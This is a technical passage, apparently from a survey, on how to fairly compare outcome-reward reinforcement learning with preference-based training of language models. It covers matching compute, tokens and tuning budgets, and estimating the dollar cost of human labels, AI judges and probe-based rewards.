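Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the policy approaches as compute grows. The midpoint C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

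Suppose two methods both start at 0.2 and have an exponent of 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 100 GPU-hours, and the slow method has a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 400.

| GPU-hours (illustrative) | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 500 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 1,000 | 0.564 | 0.629 |

An experimenter with 100 GPU-hours would recommend the fast method, and one with 1,000 would recommend the slow one. Both comparisons are correctly matched.

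Khatri and colleagues found crossings of this kind in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Runs with small batches led early but fell behind later. Limiting answers to about 14,000 tokens made early progress faster than allowing 32,000 did, but lowered the performance ceiling. For their own recipe, ScaleRL, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000.

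Small experiments can't easily use this method. Khatri and colleagues usually start fitting the curve after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because including earlier results makes the fit unstable. The outcome arm of the running example would use about a thousandth of that compute. Their estimates of the ceiling also vary by about 0.02 between identical runs, so a smaller difference between two ceilings means little.

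The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in log C to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the run on maths and code flattened in line with the sigmoid. Predictions held up well on maths benchmarks but were less reliable on coding and planning. A fitted ceiling is weak evidence if the run hasn't begun to level off.

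It is safer to measure both arms at several budgets and report where the lead changes. If the learning rate decays during training, each budget needs its own run, because a checkpoint from halfway through a long run lacks the small final updates of a shorter run. Offline DPO can use extra compute only for more passes over the same comparisons, so its performance may plateau much earlier than GRPO's unless more comparisons are added.

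### Equal updates, tokens or hours

Singh and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, while a *dense reward* gives separate credit to each part of the answer. They tested a version of dense reward that cuts each rollout at five points and samples four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment earns credit for raising that chance.

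The continuations take up 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO makes 584 updates and training with the dense reward makes 50. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| What the arms had in common | Dense reward's lead over plain GRPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| GPU time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

At equal updates, the dense reward would have looked like the better choice. Comparing at equal tokens puts it at an unfair disadvantage, because the policy never trains on the continuations and generating them in large batches is quick. The dense reward used its tokens in 0.14 GPU-hours, while plain GRPO needed 0.43. Comparing at equal GPU time corrects for this, and the dense reward still does clearly worse.

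Singh and colleagues *preregistered* the token comparison, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before they ran it. The other two comparisons were exploratory. The GPU-time comparison stops at 0.14 hours, early in plain GRPO's training. In a separate preregistered test with longer answers, both methods trained for as long as plain GRPO took to use up its tokens, and the dense reward trailed by only 3.3 points.

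Another method in the study showed the opposite reversal. It used a *critic*, which predicts success instead of sampling continuations, and led plain GRPO by 0.7 points at equal tokens but trailed by 0.7 at equal GPU time, because fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time. A token count leaves out this added time, just as it would leave out the time a preference arm spends training and running a reward model. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters and trained only on maths problems with numeric answers, so the gaps may differ in size in other settings, but the same accounting applies.

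### Equal rollouts, unequal steps

Sometimes it makes sense to leave steps unequal. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), which samples answers once, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter model, problems and verifier. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers, then report a number such as a count or median. GRPO used the same step and group sizes as the running example, and RFT sampled as many answers as GRPO, all in advance.

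| | RFT, easy problems | GRPO, easy problems | RFT, mixed problems | GRPO, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Gradient steps | 6,920 | 300 | 1,992 | 300 |
| Tokens trained on (millions) | 47.2 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
| Training GPU-hours, three runs | 21.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Accuracy (%) | 65.9 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

Chaudhry deliberately left the steps unequal. RFT trains several times on only the correct answers, while GRPO trains once on every answer, and this difference is part of what the study compares. On easy problems, RFT took 23 times as many steps as GRPO and trained on almost four times as many tokens, yet it finished below the starting model's 67.3%. Too little training therefore can't explain why RFT did worse than GRPO on those problems. On mixed problems, GRPO trained on more tokens, so that result is less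 clear. The GPU-hours for RFT also exclude the initial sampling, which all RFT runs shared.

In Chaudhry's preregistered comparison, a further pair of runs on 73 selected problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points but sampled 19,200 answers to RFT's 14,016. Chaudhry added the two comparisons with equal rollouts after the test results were known, but their gaps of 8.4 and 9.2 points suggest that extra rollouts explain little of the lead. RFT narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points when it sampled from its current policy in three rounds instead of once. Part of GRPO's advantage therefore probably comes from training on fresh answers, much as online DPO beat offline DPO in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Chaudhry used one artificial task and one model, and notes that other studies found filtered fine-tuning close to GRPO when the fine-tuning used fresh samples at every iteration.

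### Rankings that change with model size

Li used one software framework to train Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, with the same problems, optimizer and learning rate for every method. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers, with no human judgments. The methods in the table include supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the expected format, while lenient scoring accepts it anywhere in the response.

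| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.0 | not run | not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict scoring, SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. Li presents this as the main reversal, but much of it reflects how answers are formatted. Under lenient scoring, SimPO ranks only fourth of the five methods Li tested at 7 billion. The reversal between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is more robust. Under either scoring, DPO does worse than supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and better at 7 billion.

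The larger models used LoRA and the smaller ones used full fine-tuning, and this difference in training method could also have changed the ranking. Li tried both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but there is no full fine-tuning run at 7 billion parameters to check whether the same holds at that size.

Li's design isolates the choice of algorithm much better than comparisons between separately published results, but it doesn't match compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant beat DPO by 8.9 points but used 2.8 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.33. DPO might have narrowed the gap with more data or more passes. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO used far more compute than DPO and still scored slightly lower. GRPO required too much compute for Li to run it on the larger models, so the study can't show whether its lead over DPO holds at 7 billion parameters. A team that tried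 the running example on a 1-billion-parameter model to save money would face the same uncertainty about its 8-billion-parameter model.

### Tuning runs are part of the budget

Li gave every method the same learning rate, but this doesn't tune them equally, because a rate that suits one method can hold back another. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 50% improved GRPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model by 1.7 points at equal tokens. But when they doubled the learning rate of plain GRPO, it matched the more elaborate method to within 0.03 points. A paper that had tuned only the new method would have reported a real difference but wrongly attributed it to the choice of problems.

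Limozin and colleagues found an even larger effect in published work. When they trained a supervised baseline with the settings of one earlier paper, including a learning rate ten times lower than their own, its average score fell from 53.8 to 48.3. Software bugs lowered the baselines of several other papers by a similar amount. The worst bug made the optimizer use only the first part of each batch. Matching budgets can't reveal this kind of bug, because the logged step count and the operation count from the formula would still have been correct. Researchers can detect it by running the baseline in a second, independent framework.

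Chaudhry tuned only the baseline, RFT, trying nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each set of problems, 27 runs in all. GRPO used a single recipe from an earlier study. This one-sided design works because it favours RFT, which lost. If RFT had won, the extra tuning might have explained the result.

Counting the tuning also changes which method appears to use more compute. Across the three problem sets, the final RFT runs took 34 GPU-hours and the GRPO runs took 68. With the rejected trial runs included, RFT took 105. But the earlier researchers also used compute to find GRPO's settings. The budget should list inherited settings, as it does hidden labels, and mark the compute spent finding them as unknown if nobody recorded it.

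Equal tuning can mean equal numbers of trials or equal compute. In the running example, suppose each arm has 15 GPU-hours for trial runs at the speeds assumed above. That is enough for 10 GRPO runs in the outcome arm. In the preference arm, it is enough to generate the answers once and run DPO on them 15 times, so the team can try 50% more settings. Limiting both arms to 10 trials would remove that advantage but leave about 5 GPU-hours unused in the preference arm. Either rule can be fair if the team chooses it before seeing results and lists every trial, including failed ones.

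## What does each signal cost, and what does an improvement cost?

The running example still has no entry for money. To fill it in, a team multiplies each quantity in the resource ledger by its price and adds the fixed costs, which it pays once, before training starts:

$$C = F + p_L L + p_S S + p_V V + p_T T$$

L is the number of labels, S the number of sampled answers, V the number of verifier or reward-model calls, and T the GPU-hours of training. Each p is the price of one unit. The fixed costs F include writing a verifier, building tasks and training a reward model. If the same rented GPUs generate, score and train, a single GPU-hours term can replace the terms for S, V and T.

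Some costs can be either per-run or fixed. Reference answers, for example, are a per-run cost for a team that trains one model, but a fixed cost if the team trains five models on the same problems. The total also includes trial runs and failed runs.

### Prices of labels

Published prices for a human comparison are scarce, and the two best-documented ones differ by about a factor of two. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites $0.67, the price of Google Cloud's annotation service in a 2024 study. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30. That figure is based on a 2022 dataset for which crowd workers received at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, and it is near the low end of the resulting $1.33 to $1.54 per sample. Those workers were trying to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is different work from choosing between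 two summaries, so $1.30 is only a rough guide.

If a comparison takes two minutes, as the running example assumes, $0.67 amounts to $20 an hour and $1.30 to $39 an hour.

AI comparisons cost far less than human ones. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 each with GPT-4o at February 2025 prices. Banerjee and colleagues put theirs at $0.0102 for a conversation and $0.0194 for a summary, at July 2026 prices. Their figures are higher, even though their judge was a fairly small open model, because it voted 32 times on each pair. Judging made up about 99% of the cost, and with a single vote each pair would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. A human comparison therefore costs between 35 and 1,200 times as much as an AI one, not counting the human labels used to train the AI judge.

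### Prices of problems and environments

Reference answers have no standard price. Existing problem collections are often free, but Raghavendra and colleagues point out that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for new human data. Their paper cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer to an ordinary prompt.

The cost of harder material can be estimated roughly from the hours spent making it. At $39 an hour, the 28 hours spent on each prompt and rubric in ResearchRubrics would cost about $1,090, and the eight hours spent on each web-search task in Mind2Web 2 would cost about $300. Training tasks may take less time than these benchmark tasks, but specialists charge more than crowd workers.

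Developers can also buy *environments*, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software in which a model acts and an automatic check scores the result. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain that a developer with a fixed budget can have either a few handcrafted tasks with informative rewards or many automatically generated tasks that are less varied and have weaker rewards. They consider choosing the cheaper tasks the more likely mistake.

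Suppose one attempt at a long software task uses $0.10 to $1 of compute, and training takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task. Compute then costs $10 to $1,000 per task. A developer who spends $1,000 on compute for a task that cost $5 to build could probably have afforded a better task.

However, the essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a startup that builds environments and training data, so its authors benefit if developers decide to pay more per task. Any seller's price needs the same caution, because the seller may quote its most elaborate tasks, or leave out discounts and the cost of fixing tasks with faulty checks. An invoice for a delivered, working set of tasks is better evidence than a list price.

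Figures for total spending come from a wider range of people, but they don't help much with unit prices. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report that the data vendor Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025 (*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*). In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that spending across all vendors has reached roughly $7 billion a year. These totals show that human data is a major expense for the industry, but they cover every kind of data, so dividing them by a number of labels wouldn't give the price of one label.

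### Paying for each verdict or building a scorer

Some outcomes are too complicated for a simple program to check. A developer can then pay to run a strong AI model for every verdict, or pay once to train a scorer that imitates the strong model and is cheaper to run.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire AI estimated the cost of both options in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Small classifiers called *probes* read the model's internal activity and flag claims that are probably false. The policy then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. They trained all the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the claims using web searches.

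Using Gemini itself as the judge would have required 32,768 verdicts per step for 300 steps, which would have cost $344,064 at $35 per 1,000 searches. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, this cost about $3,818, or one-ninetieth as much.

The estimate for Gemini is low because it counts only search fees and assumes that no rollouts were thrown away. But the $3,818 leaves out the much larger cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 659,000 retractions and corrections. If every request used one paid search, this work cost about $58,000. The table adds this fixed cost, divided among the training runs that use the same probes.

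| Runs sharing the probes | Cost per run with probes | Saving compared with the search judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost left out | $3,818 | 90 times |
| 1 | $61,700 | 5.6 times |
| 5 | $15,400 | 22 times |
| 20 | $6,700 | 51 times |

The probes still recover their fixed cost after about 51 of the 300 steps in the first run, but a team that trains only one policy would save far less than the headline figure. Later runs can share that fixed cost only if the probes still work for them, and a new base model would need new probes. Nobody trained a policy with the search judge for comparison, so the estimate compares the cost of the two rewards but doesn't show that they train policies equally well.

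The same study shows why an improvement needs a stated starting point. Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but this figure includes the effects of flagging claims while the model answers and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer false claims than the original model. The same flagging reduced the original model's false claims by about 31% without any training. Dividing the cost of training by 58 would therefore credit training with improvements that come from flagging.

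In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of AI judges improves with price. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers and phones, and had people decide whether each agent had completed its task. They then asked 27 AI models to judge the same recordings. In the table, *balanced accuracy* is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful attempts and its accuracy on failed ones. The hard set contains 284 recordings, mostly ones the human annotators disagreed about.

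| Judge | Cost of 1,019 verdicts | Balanced accuracy, all (%) | Accuracy, hard set (%) | Balanced accuracy, hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $100 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Under $3 | 88.2 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.3 | 60.2 | 61.9 |

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B as a cheap alternative to the commercial judges. Claude Opus 4.8 costs more than 70 times as much, and its balanced accuracy is less than 4 points higher on the full set and about 8 points higher on the hard set.

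Of the two cheap judges, OS-Shepherd-9B has higher plain accuracy on the hard set, but Gemini 3 Flash has higher balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy is misleading here because 70% of the hard attempts failed, so a judge that rejected every attempt would match Claude Opus 4.8's plain accuracy.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 rollouts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. At the prices in the table, these would cost about $5,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 (the paper gives $4,000), $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

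OS-Shepherd-9B has a fixed cost too. Sun and colleagues collected 321,631 verdicts from strong AI judges to build its training data, about as many as six such runs would need. A lab that built the model only for itself would therefore need about six runs to recover the cost of the verdicts, and more to recover the cost of collecting the recordings. A team that downloads the model pays for none of this, so the ledger should list the cost as inherited, as it does for inherited labels.

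### The running example in dollars

At $1.30 each, the preference arm's 10,000 comparisons cost $13,000. The cost of the outcome arm's 2,400 reference answers depends almost entirely on where they come from:

| Source of the reference answers (illustrative) | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An existing free collection | $0 | $0 |
| Ten minutes of work at $39 an hour | $6.50 | $15,600 |
| Specialists, at an assumed price | $100 | $240,000 |

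The arms break even when the reference answers cost $13,000 in total:

$$p_{\text{answer}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times \$1.30}{2{,}400} \approx \$5.42$$

Below this price, the outcome arm's labels are cheaper. If both kinds of annotator earn $39 an hour, $5.42 pays for 8 minutes and 20 seconds of work, which is also where the two arms needed equal human time.

The break-even price changes in proportion to the price of a comparison.

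| Price of one compared pair (illustrative) | Cost of 10,000 pairs | Break-even price of a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01, AI judge | $100 | $0.04 |
| $0.67, one person | $6,700 | $2.79 |
| $1.30, one person | $13,000 | $5.42 |
| $3.90, three people at $1.30 | $39,000 | $16.25 |

With an AI judge, the preference arm is cheaper unless the reference answers are almost free. With three people judging each pair, a newly written answer at $6.50 is the cheaper choice. At a break-even price, both arms cost the same, but one may still learn more.

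Compute barely affects the result. At the speeds assumed earlier and $2.40 per GPU-hour, the outcome arm takes 1.49 GPU-hours ($3.58), and the preference arm takes 1.78 GPU-hours ($4.27) if it generates its own answers. Even if trial runs made both bills ten times larger, the difference would be about $7.

This would not hold for a large run. At the same GPU price, the 9,760 GPU-hours of RLVR for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model would cost about $23,400, the price of 18,000 human comparisons. The model's 286 GPU-hours of DPO would cost about $690. At that scale, outcome rewards could cost more than preference feedback even if every reference answer were free.

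Reusing labels can also change which signal is cheaper. Suppose a lab buys 2,400 specialist answers for $240,000 and uses them for every model it trains, while each round of preference training needs 10,000 fresh comparisons. The specialist answers become cheaper in total from the 19th model onwards, assuming the problems stay difficult enough to teach something, which is unlikely over 19 generations. At $6.50 per answer, the outcome labels would be cheaper from the second model.

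### What a fixed budget buys

To find what an improvement costs, researchers have to measure how performance changes with spending. Banerjee and colleagues did this for preference feedback by training the same models on human-labelled and AI-labelled comparisons, with the same budget for each.

The experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The two tasks were giving helpful answers in conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. The human comparisons came from existing datasets, three for helpfulness and one for summaries. For the AI-labelled data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and posts, each with two candidate answers, and Qwen3-32B picked the better answer by a majority of its 32 votes. Each base model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

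Banerjee and colleagues tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both kinds of data. For human data, they also tested a budget of $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons. Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer. They ran the training twice for each setting and averaged the results.

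AI-labelled data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. For example, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to $1,000.

Improving the models with human data cost much more than with AI-labelled data. HelpSteer3, the best human source for helpfulness, left the models close to their starting points at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it beat the best AI-labelled result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. For summaries, human data never matched AI-labelled data. Llama reached a win rate of 0.72 with AI-labelled data and 0.59 with $13,000 of human comparisons.

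Splitting $13,000 between human and AI labels didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues tested splits with 95% to 99% of the budget for human labels, because AI labels are so cheap that spending even 10% on them would buy about 14 AI-labelled pairs for each human-labelled one. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with every mixture, lower than with either source alone.

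The results depend only slightly on the estimated price of a human comparison. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. Even at $0.67 each, the 10,000 human comparisons would cost $6,700, more than six times the largest budget for AI-labelled data.

The AI judge is a bigger concern, because models that learned from one AI judge's choices may have an advantage when another AI judge grades them. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task, which is too few to rule this out. It agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. Banerjee and colleagues compare these rates with the 63% agreement that Anthropic reported for its own helpfulness data, the figure behind the earlier estimate that a comparison carries about 0.2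 bit. The judge thus agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

Equal budgets also led to very unequal amounts of training. $1,000 could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-labelled conversations. With the same batch size and two passes over the data, that gives about 100 DPO steps on the human comparisons and more than 12,000 on the AI-labelled conversations. Banerjee and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of passes the same throughout. More passes, or settings tuned for small datasets, might have improved the results for small human-label budgets.

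The study has no arm trained on outcome rewards, and its budgets exclude training compute. It therefore shows what spending on two sources of preference feedback achieves, but not whether the money would have been better spent on reference answers.

### Four measures of what an improvement costs

Let Q(B) be a model's score, in percentage points, after a budget of B dollars. Teams can then describe the cost of an improvement in four ways:

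- The average cost per point is B / (Q(B) − Q(0)). It shows what the whole improvement cost.
- The marginal cost per point is (B₂ − B₁) / (Q(B₂) − Q(B₁)). It shows what the latest points cost when the budget rose from B₁ to B₂.
- The cost to reach a target is the smallest budget at which Q(B) is at least the target score.
- The gain at a fixed budget is Q(B) − Q(0), with B the same for every method.

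Banerjee and colleagues measured Qwen's win rate on summaries at more budgets than usual, so their results can illustrate all four measures. The marginal cost in each row covers the spending since the row above.

| Spent on human comparisons | Win rate | Average cost per point | Marginal cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.41 | – | – |
| $1,000 | 0.28 | No gain | No gain |
| $7,800 | 0.42 | $7,800 | $486 |
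| $10,400 | 0.45 | $2,600 | $867 |
| $13,000 | 0.52 | $1,180 | $371 |
| $15,600 | 0.53 | $1,300 | $2,600 |

At $13,000, the gain is 11 points, at an average cost of about $1,180 per point. The marginal cost was $371 per point between $10,400 and $13,000, then rose to $2,600 per point. A team that has already spent $13,000 should use the marginal cost, not the average, to decide whether to spend another $2,600. But a team that hasn't started would have to spend $10,400 before it could gain points at $371 each.

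Linear interpolation between the measured budgets puts the cost of reaching a win rate of 0.50 at about $12,300. Training the same model on AI-labelled data raised its win rate above 0.53 for a few hundred dollars. If two methods can both reach a target, the cost of reaching it is often the clearest way to compare them.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a model that writes research reports. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to perform about as well as an earlier model of the same size that had taken roughly 13 times as many. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the saving is about $21,600. But the method relies on 9,064 machine-written research tasks with rubrics, and the GPU-hours don't include the cost of writing them. If each task cost $2.38 more than the earlier model's training tasks, the saving would disappear.

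### When cost per point breaks down

Cost per point is unreliable when the gain is small. The first $7,800 raised Qwen's win rate from 0.41 to 0.42. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the unrounded gain could be between zero and two points, so the average cost could be anywhere from $3,900 per point upward. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a win rate near 0.5 on 2,048 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The $2,600 marginal cost in the last row is unreliable for the same reasons.

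Cost per point gained is meaningless when the score falls. At $1,000, Qwen had lost 13 points, which works out to −$77 per point. A loss of 26 points would be twice as bad but would give −$38, which is closer to zero. The gain at a fixed budget avoids these problems, and a team can report it with an ordinary margin of error.

Points on different tests aren't interchangeable. An extra point of accuracy means one more correct answer per hundred, while an extra point of win rate means a judge prefers one more answer per hundred to a reference answer, so its value depends on the judge and the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the reward of all of a model's answers by 0.5 lifts a win rate of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. The budget per point gained is therefore about six times as high against the weaker opponent, even though the improvement is the same.

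If the outcome arm of the running example gained accuracy at $500 per point and the preference arm gained win rate at $1,000 per point, we couldn't say which was the better purchase. The team needs to run both tests on both arms. It can then report the cost per point of accuracy and per point of win rate for each arm. Combining the two costs into one number requires deciding how much a point on each test is worth, which depends on what the model is for.

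### When prices change

Prices change quickly, especially for AI labels, so a conclusion that holds at only one set of prices will soon be out of date. Raghavendra and colleagues show an inexpensive way to check whether a conclusion depends on prices in this way. They studied how to divide a budget between worked answers for a model to imitate and preference pairs for DPO. Their experiments covered four tasks and more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples.

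The paper's main results assume that a worked answer costs the same as a comparison. The paper also recalculates its maths and instruction-following results at other prices, with a worked answer costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. This didn't require training new models. A model trained on 1,000 worked answers and 3,000 comparisons has the same accuracy whatever the labels cost, so only its position on the cost axis changes.

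At most of these prices, the best plan was to buy some worked answers first and then spend more on comparisons. Spending the whole budget on worked answers was better only when the budget was small or worked answers were much cheaper than comparisons. In the maths task, however, GPT-4o produced the preferences by scoring solutions against a rubric that rewarded correct answers as well as the right format, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences that don't depend on correctness.

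Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that the exact division of a budget between worked answers and comparisons often matters little. With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and equal prices, 55% to 75% of the possible range of divisions came within 10% of the best result on most tasks. When they made worked answers up to ten times as expensive as comparisons, this near-best range generally widened. A team that knows its prices only roughly can therefore still choose a reasonable division.

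Wang and colleagues leave compute out of their budgets because they estimate that training costs only $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example. Leaving it out is reasonable for imitation and DPO on human labels, but the Olmo 3 figures show that it can be badly wrong for long GRPO runs.

In the running example too, a team that has trained both arms at several budgets can apply new label prices to the results without retraining. This works only if the labels stay the same, and a different price often means a different quality. One of the human sources that Banerjee and colleagues tested uses preferences from Reddit votes, which people had already cast for free. Models trained on it ended up below their starting point in all three families, so these labels would have brought no improvement even if they were free.

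## How is a fair comparison designed?

The two methods can't be matched on every resource, so an experimenter has to decide which question the comparison should answer. A team that wants to know how much an hour of human judgment improves a model should match human time and let compute differ. A team with a fixed block of GPU time should do the reverse.

| Question | Hold equal | Leave free |
|---|---|---|
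| Which signal teaches more per hour of human judgment? | Human hours, including hidden labels | Rollouts, verifier calls, steps, compute |
| Which makes better use of a fixed allocation of machines? | GPU-hours on the same hardware | Labels, and the split between sampling and updates |
| Which should a buyer fund? | Total dollars | The split between labels, tasks and compute |
| Which does more good or harm for a given amount of change to the model? | Drift from the starting model | All spending |
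| Which reaches a required standard at the lowest cost, or with the fewest side effects? | Score on one stated test | All spending, drift, scores on other tests |

Matching a resource that belongs in the last column can make the comparison unfair. Much of a reference answer's value comes from using it to grade many rollouts. If an experimenter studying human hours also limited GRPO to two rollouts per problem, most groups might give no gradient, and the outcome arm would lose for a reason unrelated to its labels. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in which researchers comparing model designs matched compute by shrinking a baseline to 20 million parameters, while the new model had 425 million.

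### Matching on drift or performance

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used drift rather than compute as the budget. They compared online and offline preference training on four tasks, using the same loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled the training pairs and later judged each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts.

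Win rates first rose and then fell as the policies drifted. Online training generally did better at the same amount of drift, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The tuning favoured the offline arm. Tang and colleagues varied that arm's learning rate, drift penalty and number of steps, but used one fixed configuration for the online arm, taken from earlier tuning on one of the tasks.

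Experimenters have to measure drift, because equal settings don't produce equal drift. In their maths experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues set the penalty β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, but β plays a different role in each loss. They also updated the reference model during online DPO but kept it fixed for GRPO, so the two penalties didn't measure distance from the same model. Experimenters should always measure drift from the original model and report whether it is per token or per answer.

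Two policies can drift by the same amount but change in different ways. One may have learned to check its arithmetic while the other has learned to write longer sentences. The label budget also still matters when drift is matched. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states its theoretical limits in terms of both the number of comparisons and the permitted drift.

Matching on performance means finding what each arm needs to reach the same score. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) did this for a method that uses signs of how strongly people prefer an answer, such as how quickly they choose it. They trained on datasets of many sizes, with simulated choices and 100 runs per setting. Their method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary preference model trained on the full set.

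Such a result holds only for the chosen target. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a method that reaches one score twice as fast as its rival may take longer than the rival to reach a slightly higher score, or never reach it.

### One set of verdicts in two formats

The cleanest test of the feedback format uses a task with known answers. The policy samples one pool of rollouts, say eight for each of the running example's 2,400 problems, and a verifier checks them all. One arm receives the verdicts as scores of 1 or 0, and the other receives them as comparisons in which a right answer beats a wrong one. Both arms therefore use the same reference answers, rollouts and verifier calls.

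Two answers tie when both are right or both are wrong. As calculated earlier, breaking ties by coin flip at a 50% success rate cuts the information from the two verdicts from 2 bits to 0.5. The experimenter should instead record ties as ties, which keeps 1.5 bits and loses only whether the tied answers are both right or both wrong.

GRPO doesn't use the missing half-bit anyway. Without clipping or a drift penalty, its update for a group of G rollouts is

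$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i\, g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G^2 s}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} (g_i - g_j)$$

where g_i is the direction that makes rollout i more likely and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore already learns only from the contrast between right and wrong answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) proves, for answers of equal length, that the squared size of the update is proportional to the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones, divided by G². This factor is 0.25 for a group of eight with four right answers, 0.11 with one, and zero when all eight tie.

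Suppose the comparison arm compares every pair in a group and scores each rollout by its share of wins, with a tie counting as half. All the right answers then get the same score, and all the wrong answers get the same lower score, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as it would from the verdicts. Any disadvantage of the comparison format must come from comparing fewer pairs, or from an optimizer that uses the pairs differently. PPO could lose more, because its value model can learn from the difference between a group that is all right and one that is all wrong, and every rollout in both groups scores one half when all pairs tie.

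The maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues came close to this design. Online DPO used one randomly chosen right–wrong pair per problem and performed about as well as GRPO. Averaging the DPO loss over every right–wrong pair instead did not substantially change its performance.

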